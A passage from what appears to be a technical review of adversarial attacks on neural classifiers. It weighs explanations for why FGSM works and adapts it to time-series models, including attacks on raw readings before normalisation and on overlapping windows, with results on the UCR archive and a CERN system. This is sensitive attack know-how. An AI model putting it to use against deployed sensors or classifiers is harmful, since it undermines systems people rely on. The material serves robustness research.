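The effect of the attack, εmn, grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same, and in practice m shrinks as n grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that networks are usually initialised so that each weight's variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, which keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. The typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n, so the effect of the attack grows only as √n.

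Tanay and Griffin (2016) make a more radical objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that if n increases while the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the original score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation has the same relative effect as before. They tested this with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s on MNIST, using the original 28 × 28 images and copies enlarged to 200 × 200. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making the classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits took perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the original images and 31 for the enlarged ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the enlarged images have 51 times as many pixels.

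Their argument about w·x holds if the new inputs repeat the old ones, as they nearly do in an enlarged image, because the score then grows in proportion to n. If the products of weights and pixels vary randomly in sign, most of them cancel and the score grows only as √n, while the change an attack makes to the score still grows as n because its effects on each input are aligned. The relative effect of the attack then grows as √n, even with m fixed.

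How much harm extra inputs do therefore depends on the weights. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs with an average absolute weight of 0.1, so that a budget of 0.1 moves its score by 1. With 10,000 inputs, three cases are possible:

| How the average weight changes | Weight at 10,000 inputs | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1 | 100 |
| It shrinks as 1/√n | 0.01 | 10 |
| It shrinks as 1/n | 0.001 | 1 |

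The last row probably describes what happened in the enlarged MNIST images. When one pixel is replaced by 51 nearly identical ones, a classifier can keep the same score by dividing the original weight among them. Penalising large weights during training encourages a linear classifier to do this.

Deep networks could do the same, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that ordinary training did not make them do so. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. The sum of the absolute input gradients grew in proportion to √n, as their theory predicts for untrained networks. Networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable, although accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. Training on PGD examples with large enough perturbations weakened and eventually removed the effect of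 size, but by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall.

Copied pixels add no information, so the data cannot have made the larger networks more fragile. Extra inputs give an attacker more values to change, and this makes a network more fragile if its weights do not shrink enough to compensate. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that many small changes can add up, but they left out how a network's weights depend on its size.

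### How straight the path is

The next claim is that a trained network is close to linear between an image and its perturbed version. This can be checked exactly in a ReLU network, because the class scores are linear functions of the input as long as no hidden unit switches between zero and a positive output. Input space therefore divides into regions, each with its own linear function.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every point where a line crosses from one of a network's linear regions into another. They drew lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network classified differently, counted the linear pieces per unit of length, and compared the counts with those along lines in random directions. They found many pieces between an image and its adversarial example, where there would be only one if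 both lay in the same region. On one of their two image datasets, ordinarily trained networks had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length along the FGSM direction as along a random one. They concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

The difference in the number of pieces did not appear in every case, since the lower quartile of the ratio was 0.99. More importantly, crossing a border need not change the gradient much, because each unit in a wide network contributes only a little to the total slope. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that, in ReLU networks with random weights, many units can switch along the step while the gradient stays almost constant.

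A rough calculation shows how much the two measures can differ. If such a network has 10,000 inputs and 100,000 hidden units, and the input's values are around 1 in size, the input has a Euclidean norm of about 100. A random perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 1 then switches about 320 of the units, or 0.3%. The line from the original input to the perturbed one therefore passes through more than 300 linear pieces, but the gradient changes by only about 8% between its ends.

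Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the line, weighting the pieces by length. The mean error was over 250%. This is much stronger evidence against near-linearity than the number of pieces, because this test measures the gradient directly.

Even so, FGSM does not need the whole gradient to stay the same. Writing g for the input gradient and η for the perturbation, the actual change in the loss is the average of

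g(x + tη) · η

as t goes from 0 to 1. Only the slope along the path enters this formula. Suppose an attack raises two inputs equally, and the gradient changes from (1, 1) at the start to (4, −2) further on. The gradient has changed by 300% of its original length, but the slope along the path is the same, since the entries add up to 2 in both cases. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not report that slope. Their result counts against the claim that networks are nearly linear around an image in every direction, and leaves open whether the loss rises steadily in the direction FGSM takes.

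Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found evidence that the linear approximation works well for very small budgets. If it holds, training on FGSM images should have nearly the same effect as penalising the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which determines the rise in the loss. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 both ways, and the results matched very closely. They also attacked the networks with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, which is too little to see. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, regardless of which training method they had used.

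A budget of 0.25 on MNIST is 50 times as large, relative to the pixel range, as the budget in these experiments, so they cannot confirm the 2014 results there. They do suggest that "steepness" is a better name for the problem than "linearity", because the steepness of the loss predicted the damage, and a function can be linear without being steep.

Consistent with this, Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks, with PGD or with a method called DiffAI, had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines. One would expect robust networks to be less linear, not more, if excessive linearity caused the weakness. A network whose output hardly changes around each image is both robust and close to linear, because a flat function is linear with a slope near zero. Training on a single-step attack can have a different effect, since Na and colleagues found signs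 of more curvature after it.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In networks with random weights, mathematicians can prove that linearity is the reason a single step works. Bubeck and colleagues study a network with n inputs and one hidden layer, whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other. The input has a Euclidean norm of √n, which means that its values are around 1 in size. The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

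1. The output is of roughly constant size, however many inputs there are, because it is a sum of many random terms that mostly cancel.
2. The Euclidean norm of the gradient is also roughly constant.
3. The gradient barely changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to its own norm, √n.

A step of roughly constant length that pushes the output toward the opposite sign is therefore enough to change the class. Relative to the input's norm, the step shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions, so with 10,000 dimensions it is around 1% of the norm, times a constant. Bubeck and colleagues add that for ReLU networks, one fixed direction would work for every input.

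They also ran simulations in which a gradient step flipped the output for all 10,000 samples when the network had one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. That success rate alone is weak evidence, because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which may be longer than the input for the smallest networks. Stronger evidence is that the average step needed stayed roughly constant as the networks grew, including networks with up to six hidden layers.

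The proof by Bubeck and colleagues does not cover networks whose width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this limit and extended the result to deep networks and to many other non-linear functions in the hidden units. Their proof also relies on a weaker condition, that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, though it may bend in other directions. This is close to what the formula for the change in the loss requires, and it shows that a single step can work without the near-linearity in every direction that Sotoudeh and Thakur looked for.

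These theorems concern a step along the gradient itself, with a limit on its Euclidean norm, so they do not strictly apply to FGSM. The difference is probably small here, because the entries of a gradient in these networks look approximately like independent draws from a normal distribution. In that case, a sign step has about 80% of the effect of a gradient step with the same Euclidean norm, so it would need to be about 25% longer to have the same effect.

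A bigger gap is that the theorems cover untrained networks. Bubeck and colleagues describe them as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis, but an untrained network has no accuracy to lose, and training might remove the weakness. The gradients of trained networks kept growing with √n on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that training usually does not remove it. Montanari and Wu also mention a proof for trained two-layer ReLU networks that classify their training data perfectly, but it covers only training sets with up to about √n examples, or about 100 images for a network with 10,000 inputs. By comparison, MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each.

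Another family of proofs relies on geometry instead of linearity. For example, if the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lies close to the boundary between two classes of reasonable size. Montanari and Wu observe that this explains why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why one gradient step finds them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that real images are not spread evenly, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution increases.

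### Boundaries that run close to the data

Tanay and Griffin constructed a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples, which shows that linear behaviour with many inputs is not sufficient to produce them. Their images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier, trained on 5,000 images of each class, separates the classes perfectly. It gives weights near zero to the noise and nearly equal weights to the right half.

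An attack on this classifier still adds up 5,000 aligned changes. But the scores of the two classes are also 5,000 pixels apart, so an attacker has to move every pixel on the right by 0.5 to reach the boundary. This turns the right half grey, which a person would also place between black and white. To move the image well into the other class, the attacker has to change the right half to the other colour. A large εmn is dangerous only if it is large compared with the distance between the classes.

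Tanay and Griffin propose that some classifiers are vulnerable because the boundary between the classes is tilted. Real images occupy only a small part of input space and hardly vary in some directions, so a classifier can give such a direction a large weight with almost no effect on its accuracy. The boundary then passes very close to the images.

For example, suppose that a classifier has two inputs, and that class A always has the values (1, 0) and class B the values (−1, 0), so the second value never varies. A classifier with the score x₁ separates the classes, and an attack needs a budget of 1 to reach its boundary. A classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ gives the same results on this data, but its boundary is tilted, so lowering both values of a class A input by 0.091 is enough to reach it. Both classifiers are linear and have the same number of inputs, but the second is 11 times as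 vulnerable as the first.

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between a linear classifier's weights and those of a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. In their experiments, stronger penalties on large weights reduced this angle, while weak penalties let the boundary tilt and produced the strongest adversarial examples. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training removes tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

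Tanay and Griffin also dispute that the 2014 examples for linear models are the same phenomenon as the panda example. The perturbation for GoogLeNet looks like meaningless fine-grained noise, whereas the one that turns 3s into 7s for logistic regression is easy to see. Tanay and Griffin think the latter resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, but Goodfellow and colleagues saw no recognisable connection with either digit. The resemblance is partly subjective, but the two perturbations also differ objectively in size, and enlarging the MNIST images did not reduce that difference.

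Tilting competes with the claim that linearity is a sufficient cause, but it does not contradict FGSM. The tilted classifier above is linear, so the sign step is the best possible attack on it within the budget. The step works because the classifier is linear, and such a small step is enough because the classifier is tilted.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

The tilted classifier's second weight does not help it classify. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks are often sensitive to small changes because the sensitivity does help them classify. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker perturbs the input. Training for accuracy rewards any useful feature, so a network will also learn non-robust ones, which predict the label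 well on clean images but which a small perturbation can reverse.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building new training sets from CIFAR-10. For the first, they chose starting images without regard to class and adjusted each one until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to a particular training image. The new images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A fresh network trained on them in the ordinary way was accurate on the normal test set and also fairly robust. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the network trained on the resulting images was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the training data can make a network robust or fragile even when the training method stays the same.

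In the other experiment, they picked a random target class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and then labelled the image with it. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for instance. A new network trained only on these images still reached good accuracy on the normal, correctly labelled test set. Because the labels had been chosen at random, the network could not have learned the right classes from the visible content of the training images. It must have learned them from the perturbations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

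The experiment's success is evidence that adversarial perturbations are not only quirks of one network's weights. But it does not show that every perturbation contains useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues say adversarial examples may have other causes. They cite examples by Nakkiran that do not exploit non-robust features. A new network trained on those examples does not learn to classify real images.

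Non-robust features are compatible with a linear explanation, as Montanari and Wu note. Suppose an input has 1,000 values, each of which averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single value is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all 1,000 predicts it correctly 99.9% of the time. If an attacker moves every value by 0.2 in the wrong direction, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the accuracy falls to 0.1%. The sum is a useful, non-robust feature, and the classifier that uses it is linear. The classifier is vulnerable because the data contain many weakly predictive values and because it adds them up.

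Straightening the tilted classifier's boundary would repair it without reducing accuracy, because the boundary tilts in an unused direction. In the example with 1,000 values, however, a classifier that ignored the faint clues could only guess, because there are no others.

Non-robust features have since become a common explanation for adversarial examples. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster training for robustness, cites Ilyas and colleagues and attributes vulnerability primarily to over-reliance on these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that this leaves out some cases, and separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in a particular network's weights. We can't tell which kind an example is from the success of an FGSM step, because the step succeeds whenever the loss rises far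 enough along one direction. A single gradient step also fools the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues, which have not learned features from any data.

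## What carries over from images to time series, and what has to change

The derivation of FGSM requires a loss that is differentiable with respect to every input value and a limit, ε, on the change to each value separately, but the values don't have to be pixels. Both conditions usually hold when a neural network takes a time series as input, so the formula applies unchanged. But ε means something different for a sensor reading than for a pixel, and an attacker often cannot change one reading without affecting others.

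### The formula for a series

Suppose a series has T time stamps and C channels, which are quantities recorded side by side, such as the three axes of an accelerometer. If x(t, c) is the value of channel c at time t, FGSM adds

η(t, c) = ε · sign(∂J/∂x(t, c))

and the approximate rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries over all T × C values. With one channel, this is the formula that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use. Ten seconds from a three-axis accelerometer at 50 readings per second give 1,500 values, and one backward pass provides all 1,500 signs.

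The formula has no term for the order of the values. Neighbouring readings in a series are usually similar, but the perturbation can jump from +ε to −ε between consecutive time stamps, which affects how easily a person would notice it.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the network's architecture. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to convolutional networks, to recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, and to transformers, which compare all positions with one another. However, the attack's effect can depend on the architecture. For example, if the early readings barely influence a recurrent network's output, FGSM still moves them by the full ε, even though this changes the output very little.

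Only the loss has to change for forecasting. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) attack models that predict future values, using mean squared error as the loss instead of cross-entropy.

### Classifiers with no ready gradient

The nearest-neighbour classifiers that long served as the baseline on the UCR archive are harder to attack this way. Many of them compare series using dynamic time warping (DTW), which allows for differences in timing. DTW matches each value in one series with one or more values in the other, keeping both in order, and adds up the squared differences. The DTW distance is the lowest total any such matching gives.

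Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, write that classifiers based on dynamic time warping (DTW) have no gradient, and use a neural network as a surrogate. This is true of the classifier as a whole, but the DTW distance does have a gradient at almost every point. For example, when DTW compares the series (0, a, 1) with (0, 1), where a is between 0 and 1, it matches the first values with each other and the last values with each other. The distance is then the smaller of a², from matching a with 0, and (1 − a)², from matching a with 1. It increases with a up to 0.5 and decreases after that. At 0.5 the slope jumps from +1 to −1, so the distance has no gradient there.

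Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, point out that such jumps occur wherever the best matching changes, and that they are likely to hamper gradient methods. They replace the minimum with a smooth approximation,

−γ · log(sum of exp(−cost/γ) over all possible matchings)

where a smaller γ gives a result closer to ordinary DTW. In the example, the slope now falls gradually and passes through zero at 0.5. *Soft-MSM* (2026) applies the same kind of smoothing to another distance that allows for differences in timing.

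The bigger obstacle is the final decision. The predicted class changes only when a different training series becomes the closest, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can soften this step too, by using a softmax to turn the distances into class probabilities. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues mention earlier work that fooled a softened nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW, though only on one simulated dataset. The gradient comes from the softened classifier, so the attacker still has to check that the altered series fools the original.

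### What a budget of 0.1 means

Image storage suggests a natural perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255 of an image's range, since 8-bit images discard them. Time series have no common storage format that would suggest a similar budget. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 heuristically, following the image papers. That is a tenth of the whole range for pixels between 0 and 1, but only a tenth of a standard deviation for a z-normalised series, which often spans four standard deviations or more.

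To convert the budget into physical units, multiply it by the standard deviation of the original series. Here is what it might amount to for a household electricity meter on two different days:

| | Family at home | House empty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 500 W | 80 W |
| Standard deviation | 400 W | 40 W |
| ε = 0.1 in watts | 40 W | 4 W |

The attacker can change each reading by ten times as much on the first day as on the second, although the meter and the budget are the same. On the second day, the attack may be impossible to carry out. If the meter records to the nearest 10 W, a 4 W change to a recorded value disappears when the system rounds it again.

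For the 85 older UCR datasets, this conversion is usually impossible, because the archive's z-normalisation removed the original means and standard deviations. We can compare results at ε = 0.1 on these datasets relative to how much each series varies, but we usually cannot calculate how many volts or degrees an attacker would have to add.

### Attacking before or after normalisation

A deployed classifier often receives raw readings and normalises them. An attacker who can only change the raw readings then needs a perturbation that still has an effect after normalisation. Z-normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reading, or multiplying every reading by a positive constant, leaves the normalised series unchanged.

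Z-normalisation turns the earlier series (2, 4, 6) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If the network's input gradient at the normalised series is (1, 4, 1), FGSM with a budget of 0.1 adds 0.1 to each normalised value, which is predicted to raise the loss by 0.6. The equivalent attack on the raw series adds 0.16 to each reading, but normalisation cancels this shift, so the loss does not rise.

The attacker should instead use the gradient with respect to the raw readings. If z is the normalised series, g the gradient there and σ the raw standard deviation, the chain rule gives

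raw gradient at time t = (g_t − mean of g − z_t · mean of g·z) / σ

Subtracting the mean of g removes the part of the gradient that would only shift the series, and the last term removes the part that would only stretch it. In the example, the raw gradient is proportional to (−1, 2, −1). FGSM now lowers the first and last readings by 0.16 and raises the middle one by the same amount. The loss rises by about 0.4, and this time the increase remains after normalisation.

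Perturbing a series before normalisation often weakens the attack less when the series is long. If FGSM raises 60% of the values and lowers 40%, the mean rises by only a fifth of ε, and most of the perturbation remains after normalisation. Normalisation removes more of it when the signs are more unbalanced. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues perturbed the archive's series, which were already z-normalised, so their results apply most directly to an attacker who can change the data after normalisation.

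Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, measured how much this matters in a working system at CERN. A crystal collimator uses a bent crystal to steer stray particles from the beam into an absorber. To align it, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record beam losses. A convolutional network classifies each window of the recording by whether the crystal is steering the particles properly. The system z-normalises each channel of each window, then pads the start of the window with zeros to reach 630 time stamps.

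Attacking the network's input directly can create series that no recording could produce. Every normalised channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and changing a single value even slightly usually breaks this. Fink and colleagues prove that such impossible inputs exist within any max-norm budget, however small. They then attacked 296 test windows with PGD and counted failed attacks both by the attack's own calculation and after running the perturbed recording through the full system and checking that the changes were allowed.

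| What the attack left out | Software | Failed attacks, own count | Failed attacks, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| The effect of the perturbation on the mean and standard deviation | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| The fact that the added zeros must stay zero | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| All preprocessing, and the link between the channels | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

In the last row, the attack seemed to fool nine windows out of ten, but fewer than one in four of its attempts worked on the real system. The middle rows also show why checking the results afterwards is not enough. Before the check, the attack that altered the padding made the network look too fragile. After the check, the network looked too robust, because some of the attack's changes were wasted on values that the system resets to zero.

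Fink and colleagues solve this by placing the normalisation and padding in front of the network as extra layers, so that the gradient reaches the raw readings. FGSM could use the same gradient. It needs a differentiable path that starts at the values the attacker can change, which may be several processing steps before the network.

### Channels and physical limits

One budget for all channels makes little sense if they have different units. A change of 2 would hardly matter for a heart rate in beats per minute, but for acceleration in metres per second squared it is a fifth of gravity. The remedy is to give each channel its own budget, ε_c:

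η(t, c) = ε_c · sign(∂J/∂x(t, c))

The derivation still holds because each value has its own limit. Fink and colleagues set each channel's budget as a fraction of the channel's standard deviation in the window, based on the noise in normal recordings. This gives the budget a physical justification, much as the 8-bit format does for images.

They also require the channels to move together to some extent, because both monitors respond to the same beam. At each time stamp, the attacker can shift both channels by the same amount, up to 0.10 standard deviations, and also shift each channel separately by up to 0.02. Suppose the gradient of the loss at one time stamp, per standard deviation, is +3 in the first channel and −2 in the second. Ordinary FGSM with a budget of 0.12 would raise the first channel and lower the second, for a predicted gain in the loss of 0.12 × (3 + 2) = 0.6. Under the linked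 budget, the best shared change raises both channels, for a gain of 0.10 × (3 − 2) = 0.1, and the separate changes add 0.02 × (3 + 2) = 0.1. The total predicted gain is 0.2, a third of the gain from ordinary FGSM, which treats the channels as unrelated.

Simple physical limits cause less trouble, because clipping enforces them just as it does for pixels. A household without solar panels can't use negative power, so if the meter shows 30 W at night, an attacker with a 40 W budget can lower the reading by only 30 W.

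Taking signs is not enough when a limit links one reading to another. For example, the reading on a meter that records total energy used can never go down. If two successive readings are 100.00 and 100.05 kWh, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 kWh might change them to 100.10 and 99.95, which would immediately look like a fault. How far the attacker can lower the second reading depends on what happens to the first, so the attacker cannot choose the best change for each reading separately. Finding the best step for the linearised loss then means solving a linear programme.

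Su and colleagues use another budget, which limits the change to 10% of each value. A reading of 200 can move by 20, while a reading of 0 cannot move at all. This is reasonable for quantities such as traffic or electricity use, where zero means nothing is happening. On normalised data, zero means average, so the rule would allow almost no change to readings near the average. Their printed formula also multiplies the gradient's sign by the value itself instead of its absolute value, which moves negative readings in the direction that lowers the loss.

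### One reading in many windows

Many systems classify or forecast a continuous recording by sliding a window along it. With a window of 96 readings that advances one step at a time, each reading appears in up to 96 windows. FGSM computes a separate perturbation for each window, so it may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. Someone tampering with the recording can give that reading only one value, which every window containing it shares.

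A natural solution is to add up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading and take the sign of the sum:

η_t = ε · sign(g_t in window 1 + g_t in window 2 + …)

This gives the largest rise in the total linearised loss when each reading gets only one change. Suppose a reading appears in three windows, with gradients of +5, −2 and −1. Attacking each window separately would raise the total loss by 8ε. A single change raises it by only 2ε, because it lowers the loss in two of the three windows. Su and colleagues base their attacks on this sum, with the 10% budget described above.

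In a test on road-traffic data, FGSM raised the mean squared error of TimesNet, a convolutional forecasting model, by 85.9% when it could perturb each window separately. The increase was only 3.8% when each reading had to have the same value in every window that included it.

The second figure probably understates what an attacker could do, because Su and colleagues chose one of the conflicting changes at random for each reading. Their own attack, which sums the gradients and takes ten steps, raised the error by 15.5%, still less than a fifth of the increase from inconsistent changes. The comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and it tests forecasting rather than classification. Still, it is a reason to doubt any result on overlapping windows that doesn't require the changes to be consistent.

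Using the sum also requires knowing future readings. Su and colleagues use windows of 96 readings to forecast the next 96. The last window that contains a given reading, together with the values it should predict, extends 191 steps beyond that reading, or almost eight days with hourly data. The method therefore suits editing stored records better than interfering with a live sensor. FGSM on a single series has a milder version of this problem, because the gradient at the first time stamp depends on the readings at all later ones, whereas someone attacking an image has every pixel from the start.

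An attack can succeed even when its perturbation has to be consistent across overlapping windows. Fink and colleagues optimised a single perturbation over 16 successive windows of one collimator recording, and the network changed its prediction from correct alignment to a weaker, unwanted effect throughout the targeted region. The conflict between windows was probably small, since neighbouring windows share all but one reading and the attack pushed the prediction away from the same class in each. They tested only one recording, so their result does not establish how often such an attack would work.

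### Why length should matter

Under the linear argument, FGSM's advantage over random noise grows with the length of the series. As with pixels, if all T weights have the same absolute size, FGSM moves a linear score about √T times as far as random changes of ±ε do. This ratio is 4.9 for a series of 24 values and 22.4 for one of 500. With C channels, it becomes √(TC).

This calculation assumes that every time stamp matters equally. If the weights differ, the ratio is the sum of their absolute values divided by their Euclidean norm, which is always less than √T. If only 24 values in a series of 500 affect the score, and do so equally, the ratio is again 4.9. The calculation also assumes that the score stays linear over the whole step and that the random changes are independent. Real sensor noise often drifts in one direction for a while, so less of it cancels.

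A larger ratio does not have to mean a stronger attack. The FCN and ResNet classifiers average over time before their final layer, which gives each time stamp a weight that shrinks roughly as 1/T. The table compares this with a constant weight of 0.05, for a budget of 0.1:

| Change in score | T = 24 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight, FGSM | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| Constant weight, random signs | 0.024 | 0.11 |
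| Weight of 1/T, FGSM | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight of 1/T, random signs | 0.020 | 0.0045 |

The ratio is the same in both cases, but with averaging it grows only because the random noise gets weaker, and FGSM is no more powerful on the longer series.

Whether the longer series is easier to fool then depends on where the evidence for its class lies. In these networks, the score for a class is the average of the scores at each time stamp, plus a constant. If we ignore the constant, a short pattern that contributes a score of 5 at each of ten time stamps, with zero elsewhere, gives an average of 1 in a series of 50 values and 0.1 in a series of 500. An attack that lowers the score by 0.3 at every time stamp leaves the first average positive but makes the second negative. If the pattern instead repeats throughout the series, neither the average nor the margin that protects the prediction shrinks with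 length.

The effect of a longer series also depends on how it became longer. Sampling the same heartbeat twice as often doubles T, but most of the added readings are nearly identical to existing ones, much as when an image is enlarged. The effect therefore again depends on whether training shrinks the weights to compensate.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues expect short series to resist attack for a simpler reason: fewer values leave less room for perturbation. They point to a dataset with 24 values per series on which the classifier was hard to fool. Su and colleagues found the opposite trend in forecasting, where the error under attack fell as they lengthened the input from 48 to 120 readings. They suggest that the extra context makes forecasts more stable. But they measured the total error under attack, not how much the attack increased it, so some of the fall may reflect better forecasts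 on clean data.

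## How far accuracy fell on time-series classifiers

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a separate ResNet on each of the 85 datasets in the 2015 version of the UCR archive, using the archive's own split into training and test series. They then perturbed the test series with FGSM and BIM, allowing each value to change by at most 0.1. Both attacks used the network's predicted class in the formula instead of the correct label.

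### The average drop

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. These figures are percentage points, not shares of the original accuracy. In the per-dataset results published in the README of their code repository, average accuracy was 83.2% on the clean series and 40.0% under FGSM, a difference of 43.3 points, so the networks lost slightly more than half of their accuracy. A relative fall of 43.2% would have left them at about 47%.

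The published accuracies under BIM average 27.3%, a drop of 55.89 points. The paper reports a drop of 56.89, which is probably a typing error. BIM's advantage over FGSM is statistically significant, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ in the paper's test.

The average gives every dataset the same weight, so BeetleFly, with 20 test series, counts as much as ElectricDevices, with 7,711. The published table also has no control with random changes of ±0.1, but the two-class datasets partly make up for this. If noise only hid the relevant pattern, a network would have to guess, and it would still be right about half the time if both classes were equally common. FGSM lowered accuracy to below 50% on 19 of the 31 two-class datasets, including 5.3% on TwoLeadECG.

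### The spread between datasets

The results vary so much that the average describes few of the datasets well:

| Dataset | Length | Classes | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoLeadECG | 82 | 2 | 100% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| ShapesAll | 512 | 60 | 91.7% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| FordA | 500 | 2 | 91.8% | 33.9% | 21.6% |
| Coffee | 286 | 2 | 100% | 50.0% | 35.7% |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 2 | 95.9% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
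| Two_Patterns | 128 | 4 | 100% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| DiatomSizeReduction | 345 | 4 | 30.1% | 46.7% | 34.6% |

Under FGSM, accuracy fell by a median of 42 points, and by about 24 to 63 points on the middle half of the datasets. It fell by more than 80 points on six datasets and by fewer than 10 on five, and it rose on DiatomSizeReduction.

A network that loses little accuracy under FGSM can still fail under another attack. On the Wafer dataset, FGSM lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 86.6%, but BIM lowered it to 7.3% within the same perturbation budget. On MiddlePhalanxOutlineAgeGroup, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 58.0% under FGSM and to 12.8% under BIM. The networks for ItalyPowerDemand and Two_Patterns withstood both attacks.

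### When the attack corrects mistakes

The network correctly classified 92 of the 306 test series in DiatomSizeReduction before the FGSM attack and 143 after it. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues treat this dataset as an exception because overfitting had already made the network's accuracy very low.

The low accuracy comes from the network, not the data. The dataset has only 16 training series. In their 2018 review, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that ResNet and FCN both reached 30% on it, while Time-CNN, a much smaller network, reached 95%. *Data augmentation using synthetic data for time series classification* (2018) reports that ResNet rose to 96% with additional synthetic training series, and that a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 97%.

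Because the attack used predicted labels, it pushed 214 of the 306 series away from a wrong class. This could explain the rise in accuracy only if many of those series moved into the right class. If FGSM had changed every prediction and moved each series at random into one of the other three classes, it would have lost all 92 correct predictions and corrected about 71 of the errors, and accuracy would have fallen to 23%. To reach 143 correct predictions, FGSM must have corrected 51 of the 214 errors if it left every correct prediction unchanged, and 143 if it changed all 92.

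Both figures are plausible for a network whose second choice is often right. Since simpler methods separate these classes almost perfectly, the overfitted ResNet may have put its boundaries slightly in the wrong place, leaving many series just on the wrong side. With few classes, a series that leaves a wrong class is also more likely to end up in the right one. ResNet was wrong most of the time on Phoneme and InlineSkate too, but those datasets have 39 and 7 classes, and FGSM lowered its accuracy from 33.3% to 15.0% on Phoneme and from 37.8% to 14.9% on InlineSkate. Accuracy therefore probably rose because FGSM moved series away from wrong predictions, although confirming this would take the predictions for individual series. Anyone can check, because Ismail Fawaz and colleagues released both the trained networks and the perturbed series.

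The two-class datasets show clearer signs of the same effect. On BeetleFly, the network got 17 of 20 series right before FGSM and 3 of 20 after it. Flipping all 20 predictions would produce this result, because the 17 correct ones would become wrong and the 3 wrong ones would become correct. The accuracies before and after the attack also add up to 100% on Wine (61.1% and 38.9%) and, under BIM, on Ham, Herring, Strawberry and yoga.

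If an attack flips every prediction in a two-class dataset with clean accuracy c, the measured drop is

c − (100 − c) = 2c − 100

For Herring, with a clean accuracy of 64.1%, this is only 28.2 points. BIM probably changed every one of the network's predictions there, even though the small drop makes the network look fairly robust. The accuracy drop therefore understates how often the attacks worked, especially on datasets where the network already made many mistakes.

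### Do short series resist?

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that some datasets resist attack partly because their series are short. Their example is ItalyPowerDemand, where a classifier must tell winter months from summer months using 24 values of electricity demand. It has the shortest series in the archive and was the second hardest dataset to attack. They plot one of its series at several values of ε, and both attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3 to change the predicted class.

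*Closed-Form Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Alignment* (2022) lists the lengths for all of these datasets except StarLightCurves. Grouping the FGSM results by length gives this picture:

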